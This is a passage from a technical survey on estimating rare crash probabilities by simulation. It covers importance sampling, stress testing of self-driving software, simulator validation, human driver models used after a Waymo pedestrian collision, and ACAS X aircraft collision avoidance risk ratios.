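The simulator adds up the criticalities of each vehicle's possible manoeuvres and changes the behaviour of only the vehicle with the highest total. For example, a car in the next lane might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of cutting in, and a cut-in might cause a crash 20% of the time. The criticality of the cut-in is the product of these probabilities, 2 in a million. If the car ahead has a 1 in 10,000 chance of braking hard, and this would cause a crash 1% of the time, the criticality of the braking is 1 in a million. The simulator makes the cut-in more likely because its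 criticality is higher. If it raises the probability of the cut-in to 3%, a rollout with the cut-in gets a weight factor of 1/3,000, and the factors for all the other vehicles stay at 1.

The tester cannot see how the developer's software works, so the crash probability in the formula comes from a model of a human driver instead. The software might fail to handle a manoeuvre that a human could handle easily. To limit the effect of such errors, the method mixes natural behaviour back into the chosen vehicle's actions, much as the earlier precaution includes 10% of base samples.

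*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports a simulated test of Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a copy of a University of Michigan test track with six signal-controlled junctions and three roundabouts. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crashed about once every 330,000 miles. The simulated human drivers came within 3% of that rate, but the researchers had adjusted the simulated drivers' errors to fit real crash statistics.

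Plain simulation would have been enough at Autoware's crash rate, since observing 100 crashes would take only about 33,000 simulated miles. For software that crashed as rarely as a human, it would take 33 million, and importance sampling would save far more simulation. The result is therefore good evidence about Autoware but weaker evidence of how well the method works on software that is nearly ready for public roads.

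The test also revealed that Autoware failed to get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly. Its developers fixed the fault.

A separate part of the study tested 14 driving skills in prepared scenarios, and Autoware passed six. It did worst when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, crashing in 79% of runs. Averaging these percentages would not give a crash rate, because the researchers chose the cases to cover different levels of difficulty instead of sampling them as often as they occur in real traffic. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator, gives this as the reason predefined scenarios cannot produce reliable crash rates.

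### Learned generative samplers

Neural networks can represent far more complicated distributions than a bell curve. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Wang, Schlichting and colleagues trained diffusion models, networks that turn random noise into samples step by step, to generate failures at an intersection. A self-driving car arrives from the south and another car from any of the four directions. The self-driving car measures the other's position and speed with random errors, and the network generates sequences of errors that lead to a collision.

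Training resembles the cross-entropy method. The network generates a batch of error sequences, the simulator runs them, and the network trains again on the 10% that came closest to a collision. This training needs no crash recordings. The researchers compared the result with the 5,020 failures from three weeks of plain simulation mentioned in the first section.

| Other car comes from | Plain failures per million runs | Failure rate, cross-entropy | Failure rate, diffusion |
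|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 0% | 21.3% |
| West | 21.7 | 0.69% | 0.94% |
| East | 92.5 | 1.38% | 1.60% |
| North | 757 | 1.30% | 0.48% |

When the other car came from the south, failures were so scattered that the cross-entropy method, which used a single bell curve, found none in 32 hours. The diffusion model took 16 hours to train and then produced a collision in about a fifth of its samples. For the other directions, the two methods produced failures at similar rates, but the diffusion model covered about twice as much of the variety of real failures. It still covered only 43% of that variety when the other car came from the west.

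The plain simulations also show why a failure probability depends on the base distribution. Together they give about six failures per million runs, but 92% of the runs had the other car coming from the south, because failures are rarest there and the researchers needed more runs to collect enough of them. If all four directions were equally likely, the failure probability would be about 220 per million.

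Wang and colleagues do not report a probability calculated from the diffusion samples. If a network drew exactly from the ideal distribution, and the engineer could calculate its density q*(x), a single failure x would give the failure probability, p = b(x)/q*(x). But a diffusion model produces samples without directly giving the density needed to weight them.

Other methods use a sampling distribution whose density can be calculated. A *normalizing flow* is a network that transforms random numbers from a simple distribution into samples from a complicated one through reversible steps, so the density of those samples can be calculated exactly. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* adjusts the distribution of the flow's inputs, where failures may be easier to cover. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*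 (2025) uses a simpler method, a kernel density estimate, instead of a flow because it takes less computation. The method runs plain simulations, then builds the sampling density by placing a small bump of probability on each selected sample and adding the bumps together.

### Searching for likely failures

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely way to make a system fail. In Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, the system is the planner of a self-driving truck from Torc Robotics. A car merges in front of the truck, and at each time step the learning program adds an error aₜ to the position at which the truck perceives the car. The program's reward has two parts:

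- During the run: log p(aₜ) at each step, where p(aₜ) is the probability density of that error under the sensor model.
- At the end: 0 if the truck hits the car, and otherwise a large penalty that grows with the smallest distance between them.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reward is highest for the most probable series of errors that causes a collision. Before the program has found a collision, it uses the distance penalty to measure whether it is getting closer to one.

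Plain sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. When a textbook car-following formula replaced the truck's planner, 40% of plain runs failed, so methods that work on such simple drivers may not work on commercial software. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, at a computing cost of about two cents per collision. A diffusion sampler caused nine collisions, a rate of 3.1%, at about 52 cents per collision.

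The 94.6% measures how well the program learned to cause collisions, and none of these percentages is the truck's failure probability. From the 2,000 plain runs, we can be 95% confident that this probability is below 0.15% under the assumed sensor errors. The searches show that it is above zero but don't narrow the range further. The researchers set the assumed errors at the upper limit for acceptable sensors, so the errors of the truck's own sensors may be smaller.

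Finding the likeliest failure is not enough to determine the total probability of a crash. Suppose ten independent standard normal disturbances act on a car. With one version of its software, the car crashes when the first disturbance exceeds 4.75. With another, it crashes when the combined size of all ten, the square root of the sum of their squares, exceeds 4.75. A first disturbance just over 4.75 with the others at zero is among the likeliest failures for both versions, and has the same probability density in each. But the car crashes once in a million runs with the first version and in 1.2% of runs with the second, because many more combinations of disturbances make the second fail.

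The collisions found by search are most useful for repairing software. Warner and colleagues looked for common patterns in 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing and found three groups. Errors in the distance ahead mattered more than sideways errors, and the typical error sequence from each group caused collisions again in similar scenes. Of the diffusion sampler's nine collisions, they classed five as planner failures and four as unavoidable, because the truck could not have braked hard enough. Engineers can fix the first kind by changing the planner, but the second may require better sensors or a larger following distance.

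The search can also concentrate on one weakness. The failures found by adaptive stress testing tended to follow a similar pattern, while the diffusion sampler's were more varied and more likely under the sensor model. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that searches for individual failures, called *falsification*, usually cover only some of the ways a system can fail. It proposes an importance-sampling estimate with a guarantee that, for a finite number of samples, bounds the estimate's distance from the true probability at a given confidence level.

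An engineer can search for the likeliest failure and then sample around it to estimate the probability of failure. In the normal-distribution example, the search would end at 4.75, and 540 samples centred there would give the probability to within 10%. Janson and colleagues' motion planner, described earlier, works this way. The estimate depends on the search finding every important kind of failure.

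## When a simulated crash probability is wrong

If a search misses an important kind of failure, the estimated crash probability is too low, and its calculated error does not reflect the omission. Even if the search finds every kind, the estimate can be wrong because real traffic differs from the simulation.

### Failures the sampler never reaches

In the normal-distribution example, the car crashed when a random quantity X exceeded 4.75. Suppose X measures a crosswind, and the car also crashes when an equally strong gust from the other side puts X below −4.75. The crash probability then doubles, from 1.02 to 2.03 in a million.

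An engineer who knows only about the first kind of crash centres the sampler on +4.75. The sampler then produces a value below −4.75 about once in 10²¹ samples, or about once in 30 million years at a million samples a second. With 540 samples, the engineer gets an estimate near 1.02 in a million and a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 1.22, which excludes the true value. With 54,000 samples, the interval shrinks to between 1.00 and 1.04.

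The estimator is still unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible experiments is correct. That average depends on samples below −4.75, which would each have a weight of at least about 500 trillion but are so rare that no one will ever run an experiment that contains one.

The failures a sampler misses can also be more common than the ones it finds. If the car crashed in gusts below −3.8, the true probability would be 73 in a million, but the same sampler would still give an estimate of about one in a million, with the same narrow interval.

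*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result and warns that the cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting can fail in the same way. The earlier precaution of drawing 10% of samples from the base distribution limits the weights but hardly helps here, because only 54 of the 540 samples would come from that distribution, and it produces a gust below −4.75 about once in a million samples.

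### A certified upper bound

Arief and colleagues' solution is to estimate the probability of a larger region that is certain to contain every failure. Their method has four steps:

1. Simulate a first batch of situations, chosen by any rare-event method, and record which ones end in a crash.
2. Rule out every situation that is milder in all respects than one that ended safely. Treat everything else as a possible crash.
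3. Train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary around the possible crashes, and move the boundary outwards until none of them lies outside it.
4. Find the likeliest point in each part of the enlarged region, centre a bell curve on each of these points, and use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the whole region.

For example, if the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² for three seconds without causing a crash, step 2 rules out all braking that is both gentler and shorter. The enlarged region contains every real crash and some safe situations, so its probability is an upper bound on the crash probability. Sampling error can push the estimate of that bound below the true crash probability, but the method keeps the chance of a noticeable shortfall under a chosen limit.

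Step 2 assumes that making a dangerous situation more extreme never makes it safe. Driving software can violate this assumption, for instance by reacting promptly to hard braking but ignoring a gradual slowdown. The engineer also has to know which directions count as more extreme. In the crosswind example, an engineer who assumed only positive gusts were dangerous would miss half the crashes.

The first test had two random variables and a true probability, as low as four in 10²⁴, that the researchers could calculate. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve gave about half the true value, although its calculated error was mostly below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. The true value was between the certified lower and upper bounds every time. Without the neural network, the upper bound was up to a hundred times looser, because the rough boundary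 had many unnecessary corners and each one needed its own bell curve.

In the second test, a car controlled by a textbook car-following formula drove behind a human-driven car for a minute. The lead car's motion depended on 15 random accelerations. Arief and colleagues report that checking whether the crash probability was below one in 100 million would take 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds with their method, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. They say this task only comes close to meeting their assumption, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. The true crash probability is also unknown.

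*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, states explicitly that the method assumes the input distribution is known. The certificate therefore protects against missed failures in the simulator but not against an incorrect input distribution.

### How far the real probability can be from the simulated one

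The *total variation distance* d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A crash is an event, so

P_real(crash) ≤ P_sim(crash) + d

Suppose a simulator gives a crash probability of one in 100 million per encounter and matches the road in 999 encounters out of 1,000. By most standards that is an excellent simulator. But the real crash probability could be as high as about one in a thousand, 100,000 times the simulated figure, if the remaining encounter always contained something that the simulator lacks and the car cannot handle.

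A simulator can support a claimed crash probability of one in 100 million per encounter only if the encounters it leaves out have a combined probability below one in 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million recorded encounters. If the car itself had driven that many, the developer could simply count the crashes.

The bound describes the worst case, and a typical error changes the crash probability by less. In the original example, the car crashes only when X exceeds 4.75. Suppose the simulator uses a standard deviation of 1 for X, but the real one is larger.

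| Real standard deviation | Total variation distance | Real crashes per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.3 |
| 1.10 | 4.6% | 7.9 |
| 1.25 | 11% | 72 |

If the real standard deviation is 1.10, the true crash probability is 7.9 per million, far below the bound of 46,000 per million but nearly eight times the simulated probability. A comparison of simulated and real ordinary driving might not detect the difference in standard deviation.

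A limit on the ratio of the two densities would be more useful. If no situation that ends in a crash is more than K times as likely on the road as in the simulator, then

P_real(crash) ≤ K × P_sim(crash)

If K = 10 and the simulated probability is one in 100 million, the real one is at most one in ten million. K is hard to justify because it has to hold for the rarest situations, where recordings are scarcest. If the simulator gives a manoeuvre a probability of one in ten million, showing that it is at most ten times as common on the road takes about three million recorded encounters in which it never occurs. If the simulator used a bell curve, K would have to be at least about 70,000 to cover crashes caused by the extreme deviations that Chen, Huang and colleagues found in recorded driving.

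There may be no finite K at all. With a real standard deviation of 1.10, the density ratio is 6.4 at X = 4.75 and 21 at X = 6, and it keeps growing. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) derives bounds that need only an average. If r is the density ratio and α is any number above 1, they imply that

P_real(crash) ≤ (E_sim[r^α])^(1/α) × P_sim(crash)^(1 − 1/α)

In this example, the best choice of α is about 5.6, which gives a bound of 15 crashes per million when the true figure is 7.9. But if real errors have a much heavier tail than a bell curve, the average is infinite for every α and the bound is useless.

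Simulation can support claims about crashes too rare to count, if each crash combines conditions that are common enough to measure. Suppose one kind of crash requires hard braking (1 encounter in 10,000), a blocked escape lane (1 in 1,000) and a wet road (1 in 10). Engineers can measure each frequency from recordings, and multiplying them gives one in 100 million. That result is correct only if the conditions are independent. If drivers brake hard five times as often in the wet as they do on average, the crash is five times as likely as the multiplication suggests.

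### Validating the simulator

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy it is meant to test. Suppose the simulator predicts the crash rate of one version of the software, π, almost perfectly. The developer then replaces π with a new version, π′. Once in 100 million times, π′ does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator probably has no model of how people react to that manoeuvre, because π never performed it, so its predicted crash rate for π′ can be wrong.

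The argument shows that a simulator that matches reality for one version of the software is not guaranteed to match it for the next. This does not mean that simulators usually fail after an update, and a small change to the software may leave most of its behaviour the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were also promoting an alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which they proposed in the same paper.

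One response is to validate the simulator one scenario at a time. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe a testing programme of this kind at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. It covers conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action. A developer can compare each simulated conflict with recordings of similar ones, which is easier than validating simulated traffic as a whole.

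The comparison has to include what the simulation simplifies. UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021 for automated lane-keeping systems, sets benchmarks by running models of human drivers through three types of scenario, each described by a few parameters. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) tests this simplification by running the driver models on real recorded scenarios and on their parameterized versions. For example, a cut-in described only by speed and distance leaves out that the driver braked halfway through, which might decide whether the cars collide.

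Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that passing a set of scenarios is weak evidence that the software will handle others, because developers can fit it to the test. Keeping some scenarios secret would reduce this problem, but the test would still miss types of scenario that nobody has thought of.

Developers can also run the same test in the simulator and in reality. Arief, Bai and colleagues mention experiments on proving grounds, on public streets and in *mixed reality*, where a real car reacts to simulated traffic. Matched tests are good at finding errors that affect every run, such as a braking distance that is a metre too short, but they reveal little about rare errors. If 300 matched pairs all agree, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of such pairs would disagree, so the odd manoeuvre in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example could still go undetected.

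*Sensitivity analysis* asks how much the crash probability would change if the simulator's parameters were slightly wrong. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, measure the relative change in a rare probability as a parameter θ changes:

S = d log P(crash) / dθ = E[ d log b(x) / dθ | crash ]

The right-hand side is an average over runs that end in a crash, so a developer who has collected crashes by importance sampling can reuse them, with their weights. In the example with a threshold of 4.75, S for the standard deviation is 23.5, so a 1% error in the standard deviation changes the crash probability by roughly a quarter. This is more than twice the 10% sampling error from 540 samples.

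Dupuis and colleagues also derive a limit on S that holds for every event of a given probability, so a developer need not design a sampler for each kind of crash. In this example their limit is about 31, not far above the true value. The standard limit from statistics is about 1,400, because it grows as the event becomes rarer. A developer can use such limits to find parameters that hardly matter and focus on measuring the rest. The method varies only the simulator's existing parameters, so it cannot detect a kind of behaviour that the simulator lacks.

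The models of human behavior may be the weakest part of a simulation. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) took a published driver model and fitted it separately to each of 3,279 real lane changes. When the model drove under the same conditions as the original driver, it crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases. In the others, it kept unrealistic safety margins. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that fitting a model to a recording does not ensure that it can drive through the same scene.

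### Learned world models

A *world model* is a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop in response to the car's actions, often by generating video. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), a main reason for using them in self-driving is that examples of near misses, unusual weather and odd road layouts are hard to collect on real roads. Some systems turn a written request for a dangerous scene into paths for the vehicles and then generate the scene. *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025), another survey, describes the use of world models in closed-loop tests, where the generated world responds to the software being tested.

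Tests of these models have found serious errors. *WorldLens* (2025) compared driving world models on visual quality, geometry, response to the car's actions, usefulness for other driving tasks and human ratings. No model did well on everything. Those with realistic textures often broke the laws of physics, and those with stable geometry behaved less realistically. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026) argues that evaluations still focus on visual plausibility and similarity to recorded data, so a scene can look realistic and be unsuitable for industrial testing. It proposes checking whether a vehicle could physically follow the generated paths. If a generated car stops from 25 m/s within 20 metres, it decelerates at nearly 16 m/s², far more than ordinary tyres allow, and a crash into it is not evidence of a fault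 in the driving software.

Even a physically correct world model does not establish how often a scene occurs. If a situation arises once in a million scenes, a dataset of 250,000 scenes, the size of Argoverse 2, has a 78% chance of not containing it. A model trained on that dataset might still generate the situation by combining things it has seen, but the frequency would depend on how the network generalizes, not on how often the situation was observed. A scene generated from a written request comes with no estimate of how often it occurs, so a developer cannot weight it to estimate a crash rate.

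*SaFeR* (2026) stays closer to the data. It first learns a realistic model of traffic, then chooses more dangerous movements for other vehicles from among those that are fairly likely under the model. It also uses reinforcement learning to estimate which situations the tested car could still escape, and it avoids crashes that no driver could prevent. Leaving out those crashes makes the scenes more useful for finding faults that engineers can fix, but it would make an estimate of the crash rate too low, because the rate includes unavoidable crashes.

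### What would a human driver have done?

Companies also use simulation after a crash, to estimate how a human driver would have done in the same situation. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and crossed the road quickly between that car and a large SUV in front of it. She reported minor injuries.

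Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that a Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit a pedestrian. Waymo used its peer-reviewed model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

This comparison is sensitive to reaction time. Suppose both drivers brake at 8 m/s². Slowing from 17 to 6 mph then takes 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2. A car at 17 mph covers the 2-metre difference in about a quarter of a second. If the modelled driver had reacted another 0.15 seconds later, the impact would have been at the full 17 mph.

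The comparison also assumes that the human driver would have been in the same place at the same speed. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have avoided the emergency stop by adapting to the chaos of the school drop-off or taking a different route. On the same assumptions as before, a human who reacted a quarter of a second later than the car but approached at 12 mph would have slowed to about 2 mph over the same distance. A modest difference in approach speed could therefore outweigh the car's faster reaction. The US road-safety regulator is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school zone, and in March 2026 the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

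*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) distinguishes *conflict avoidance*, which means staying out of dangerous situations, from *collision avoidance*, which means responding well once in one. The study tests only collision avoidance, by comparing Waymo's software with a human model called NIEON in reconstructions of fatal crashes. Waymo (2022) introduced NIEON as an unimpaired driver who always watches the conflict. Real drivers are sometimes drunk or looking at a phone, so NIEON is a stricter standard for reactions than the average driver, but it leaves out how that driver would have approached the scene.

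Models of human drivers can also determine whether a system meets a legal requirement. UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to avoid reasonably preventable collisions, which it defines using simulated drivers. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that the regulation offers two models of a careful and competent driver, one of them based on reaction time. If a model reacts too slowly, some preventable crashes will count as unpreventable, and the requirement will be too easy to meet.

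In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON that it developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a human would react. ReD also models whether the driver would brake, swerve or do both, and how that choice changes as the situation develops. Waymo uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe the research model behind it. Most of them work at Waymo. The model repeats this cycle:

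1. It estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast it appears to grow. Very slow growth is invisible to it, as it is to people.
2. A particle filter samples possible futures for the other vehicle. At first it favours those that obey traffic rules, but it gives this up if the other vehicle starts breaking them.
3. The model measures how badly its current plan fits these futures, a quantity called surprise, and adds it up over time. It makes a new plan only when the total reaches a threshold, which reproduces human reaction delays.
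4. The cross-entropy method searches a limited number of new plans for the best balance between avoiding a collision, keeping up speed, staying in the lane and driving smoothly. Moving a foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car crosses into the lane. They then tested it without further adjustment on a third emergency, in which a car turns into the driver's path at a junction. In two versions of that test, each with 26 human drivers in a simulator, the model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. Like the human drivers, it crashed often in the harder version and rarely in the easier one. This is better evidence than a good fit to the first two emergencies, although with 26 drivers a human crash rate near 50% has a standard error of about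 ten percentage points.

The model's crash rate depends strongly on details that nobody can observe directly. In the hardest of the oncoming-car tests, where most human drivers also crashed, the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. When Schumann and colleagues had it consider ten times as many plans, the rate fell to 51.6%. In the harder junction test, removing either the build-up of surprise or the randomness in the model's predictions eliminated crashes. They kept these features because the model behaved more like the participants with them. A company that used a different version could reach a very different conclusion about whether a human would have crashed.

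Waymo says ReD can anticipate risks and avoid conflicts, which would answer part of Koopman's objection. But in all three comparisons with human drivers, another vehicle suddenly created the conflict. The model also assumes that other road users do not react to the driver, and its perception covers objects directly ahead that grow larger as they approach. Schumann and colleagues note that the model would need further perceptual measures to represent how drivers detect sideways movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street.

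## Collision avoidance for aircraft and drones

Aviation authorities already accept simulation as a large part of the evidence for aircraft collision avoidance systems. These systems warn pilots in the last minute before a possible collision and tell them how to escape. They are the last protection, after flight planning and air traffic control. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the mid-air collision rate for large passenger and cargo jets at about one in 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. These jets fly about 75 million hours a year, so they collide about once every nine years, which is too rare to show whether a new system works better than the old one.

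### From fixed rules to a table of costs

The older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines. If they would pass too close, it assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds and picks the gentlest climb or descent that gives enough vertical separation. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller whose instruction contradicted TCAS. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), reversing the advice to the other crew would have prevented the collision, but the TCAS rules did not allow for this.

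Its successor, ACAS X, treats an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, like those in the section on tree search. In the version for airliners, the state consists of the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. In the model, the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot's response delay varies. There is a large penalty for a near collision, a small one for an advisory, and further penalties for strengthening or reversing an advisory.

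A computer fills in the table one second at a time, working backwards from the moment of possible collision. The total penalty for an advisory is its immediate penalty plus the average penalty of the states that may follow one second later, assuming the system then gives the best advisory. The computer can look up those later penalties because it has already entered them in the table.

Suppose the designers assign a penalty of 1,000 to a near collision and 1 to an advisory. If the chance of a near collision is 0.5% without an advisory and 0.1% with a climb, the expected penalties are 5 and 2, so the system advises a climb. If the chance without an advisory is only 0.15%, the expected penalty is 1.5 without an advisory and still 2 with a climb, so the system issues no advisory. By choosing the penalties, the designers therefore decide how much risk to accept to avoid a needless alert.

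Kochenderfer and colleagues needed as many as 10 million states. The calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. It used no random sampling, because working backwards covers every path the model allows.

In flight, the system represents its belief about the other aircraft as a set of weighted samples, much like the particles described earlier. Every second it averages the table's costs over this belief and chooses the advisory with the lowest average. For example, the other aircraft may be slightly above or slightly below:

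| Advisory | Cost if above (60%) | Cost if below (40%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 90 | 5 | 56 |
| Descend | 5 | 90 | 39 |
| None yet | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The best choice is to wait. If the next reading raises the probability of "above" to 90% and the penalties stay about the same, descending has an expected penalty of 13.5 and the system orders a descent. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that their optimized logic similarly waits when aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, and that this surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years.

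This is the QMDP approximation from the section on tree search. It neglects actions that reveal information, but this probably does less harm here because the sensors measure the other aircraft every second, regardless of the advisory.

### Versions for drones

*ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, lists which version of the system serves which aircraft. Katz and colleagues describe the manoeuvres. Drones often can't climb as well as airliners, so their versions use gentler vertical advisories and add turns.

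| Version | Aircraft | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners | Vertical |
| ACAS Xu | Large drones | Vertical and horizontal |
| ACAS sXu | Small drones | Vertical and horizontal |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and air taxis | Vertical and horizontal |

The airliner version is furthest along. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopted the international provisions for it in March 2022 (*Adoption of Amendment 91 to Annex 10, Volume IV*, 2022). The standard for ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, is DO-386, or ED-275 in Europe, according to minutes from the US standards body RTCA (2021). The standard for small drones, ASTM International's *ASTM F3442/F3442M-23* (2023), uses ACAS sXu as its reference design, so other designs can also comply. ACAS Xr is at an earlier stage. A report published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes flight tests of a prototype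 on two drones.

A published standard does not by itself permit use. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (April 2025) stated that no future ACAS versions, including those for drones, had yet been approved for European airspace.

A drone whose pilot is on the ground also depends on a radio link. In *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2*, Serres, Gill and colleagues (2022) simulated drones that only just met the minimum standards for detecting and avoiding other aircraft. They found the permitted three-second interruption of the link acceptable. Testing at the minimum is stricter than testing typical equipment, which usually exceeds it.

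### Encounter models and the risk ratio

Aviation safety studies count *near mid-air collisions* (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Fewer than one in ten NMACs is an actual collision, according to Katz and colleagues. Simulations that count NMACs don't need to model each aircraft's exact shape.

To produce realistic encounters, engineers build an *encounter model* from radar recordings. The US models behind ACAS X used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The method has five steps:

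1. Find close encounters in the tracks and extract altitudes, speeds, turns and climb rates.
2. Fit a probability distribution to the starting conditions. It has to keep the links between variables, such as the higher speeds of aircraft at higher altitudes.
3. Fit a second distribution to the way these variables change from one moment to the next.
4. Draw a starting situation and extend it step by step into a complete encounter.
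5. Simulate the encounter with the collision avoidance system and without it.

If air traffic control is handling both aircraft, the model samples their paths jointly, because a controller's instructions link them. For aircraft flying by sight without a controller, it samples each path separately.

Near mid-air collisions are rare even among encounters, so engineers use importance sampling, for example by simulating a larger share of encounters in which the aircraft would pass within 500 feet horizontally.

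The *risk ratio* is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. With wᵢ as the weight of encounter i and f equal to 1 for an NMAC and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

risk ratio = Σ wᵢ f_with(xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ f_without(xᵢ)

The top line also includes NMACs that the system causes, for example by telling a pilot to climb into an aircraft that would have passed safely above.

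Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of 0.125) if one aircraft has it and 62 (a risk ratio of 0.016) if both have it and both crews respond. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) simulated 500,000 encounters and, with both crews responding, got a risk ratio of 0.0159 for the current version of TCAS and 0.0161 for the previous version.

The risk ratio depends heavily on both crews responding. If one of the two crews ignores its advisory in a tenth of encounters, and this is no worse than having no system on that aircraft, the risk ratio is 0.9/62 + 0.1/8 = 0.027, about two thirds higher than when both crews always respond.

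Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted a risk ratio of 0.0480 for an early version of ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS, a 46% reduction in risk. Their text gives the reduction as both 47% and 54%, but 54% appears to be the share of the risk that remained.

Later results depended heavily on which encounters the engineers simulated. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce official comparisons on three sets:

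| Encounter set | Encounters | NMACs per million, TCAS | NMACs per million, ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM, from US radar data | 6.0 million | 218 | 174 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 436 | 363 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 41,060 | 18,730 | 54% |

If the encounters had equal weights, every count behind this table would be above 1,000 and have a relative error of about 3% or less. Sampling error therefore cannot explain why the improvement is 54% on one set and no more than 20% on the others. The third set contains far more dangerous encounters, and ACAS Xa's advantage over TCAS is larger in those encounters. ICAO's *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* (2020) used a figure of about 20%.

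The same proposals would also correct a long-standing ICAO requirement. It had said that fewer than one in a million tracks from a common type of transponder could show an aircraft that didn't exist. While preparing the rules for ACAS X, reviewers concluded that this figure was incorrect and proposed one in a thousand instead.

Flight tests cannot replace the simulations. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters, and even if all 279 had succeeded, the team could only have concluded, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in such encounters was below about 1%. The flights did let the team check the simulator against real aircraft, and they revealed several faults. A nine-month trial in ordinary traffic led to further changes.

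### What stress testing found

An overall ratio doesn't describe the encounters that still go wrong. Lee and colleagues looked for them with adaptive stress testing, the search for likely failures described earlier. Their program controlled the random part of the simulated pilots' flying. In the simulation, the sensors had no errors, and pilots always obeyed the first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three.

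The search started from 100 encounters between two aircraft and reached a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the advisory but before the pilots had responded, so a climb that had been correct five seconds earlier took one aircraft towards the other. Other failures involved a very fast turn, a sudden dive or climb towards the other aircraft, or a pilot who flew opposite to the advisory before obeying it. Most had more than one cause. The 18% is the success rate of the search, and the probability of an NMAC in flight is far lower.

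With three aircraft, the search reached a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 25 of 100 encounters. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft sends the other a message not to climb or not to descend. An aircraft that gets conflicting messages normally stays level while the others go around it. In some of the failures, all three got conflicting messages, so they received the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The developers of both ACAS X and TCAS already knew of this flaw and were working on it.

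Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which only one of the two systems failed. From 2,700 starting points, they found 10 in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only TCAS failed. If both kinds were equally easy to find, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance in about one search in 20, so the counts alone are modest evidence that ACAS X is safer. The individual cases are more informative because they show how ACAS X can fail. It gives fewer needless alerts partly because it waits longer, and this sometimes left too little time when an aircraft was climbing or descending steeply.

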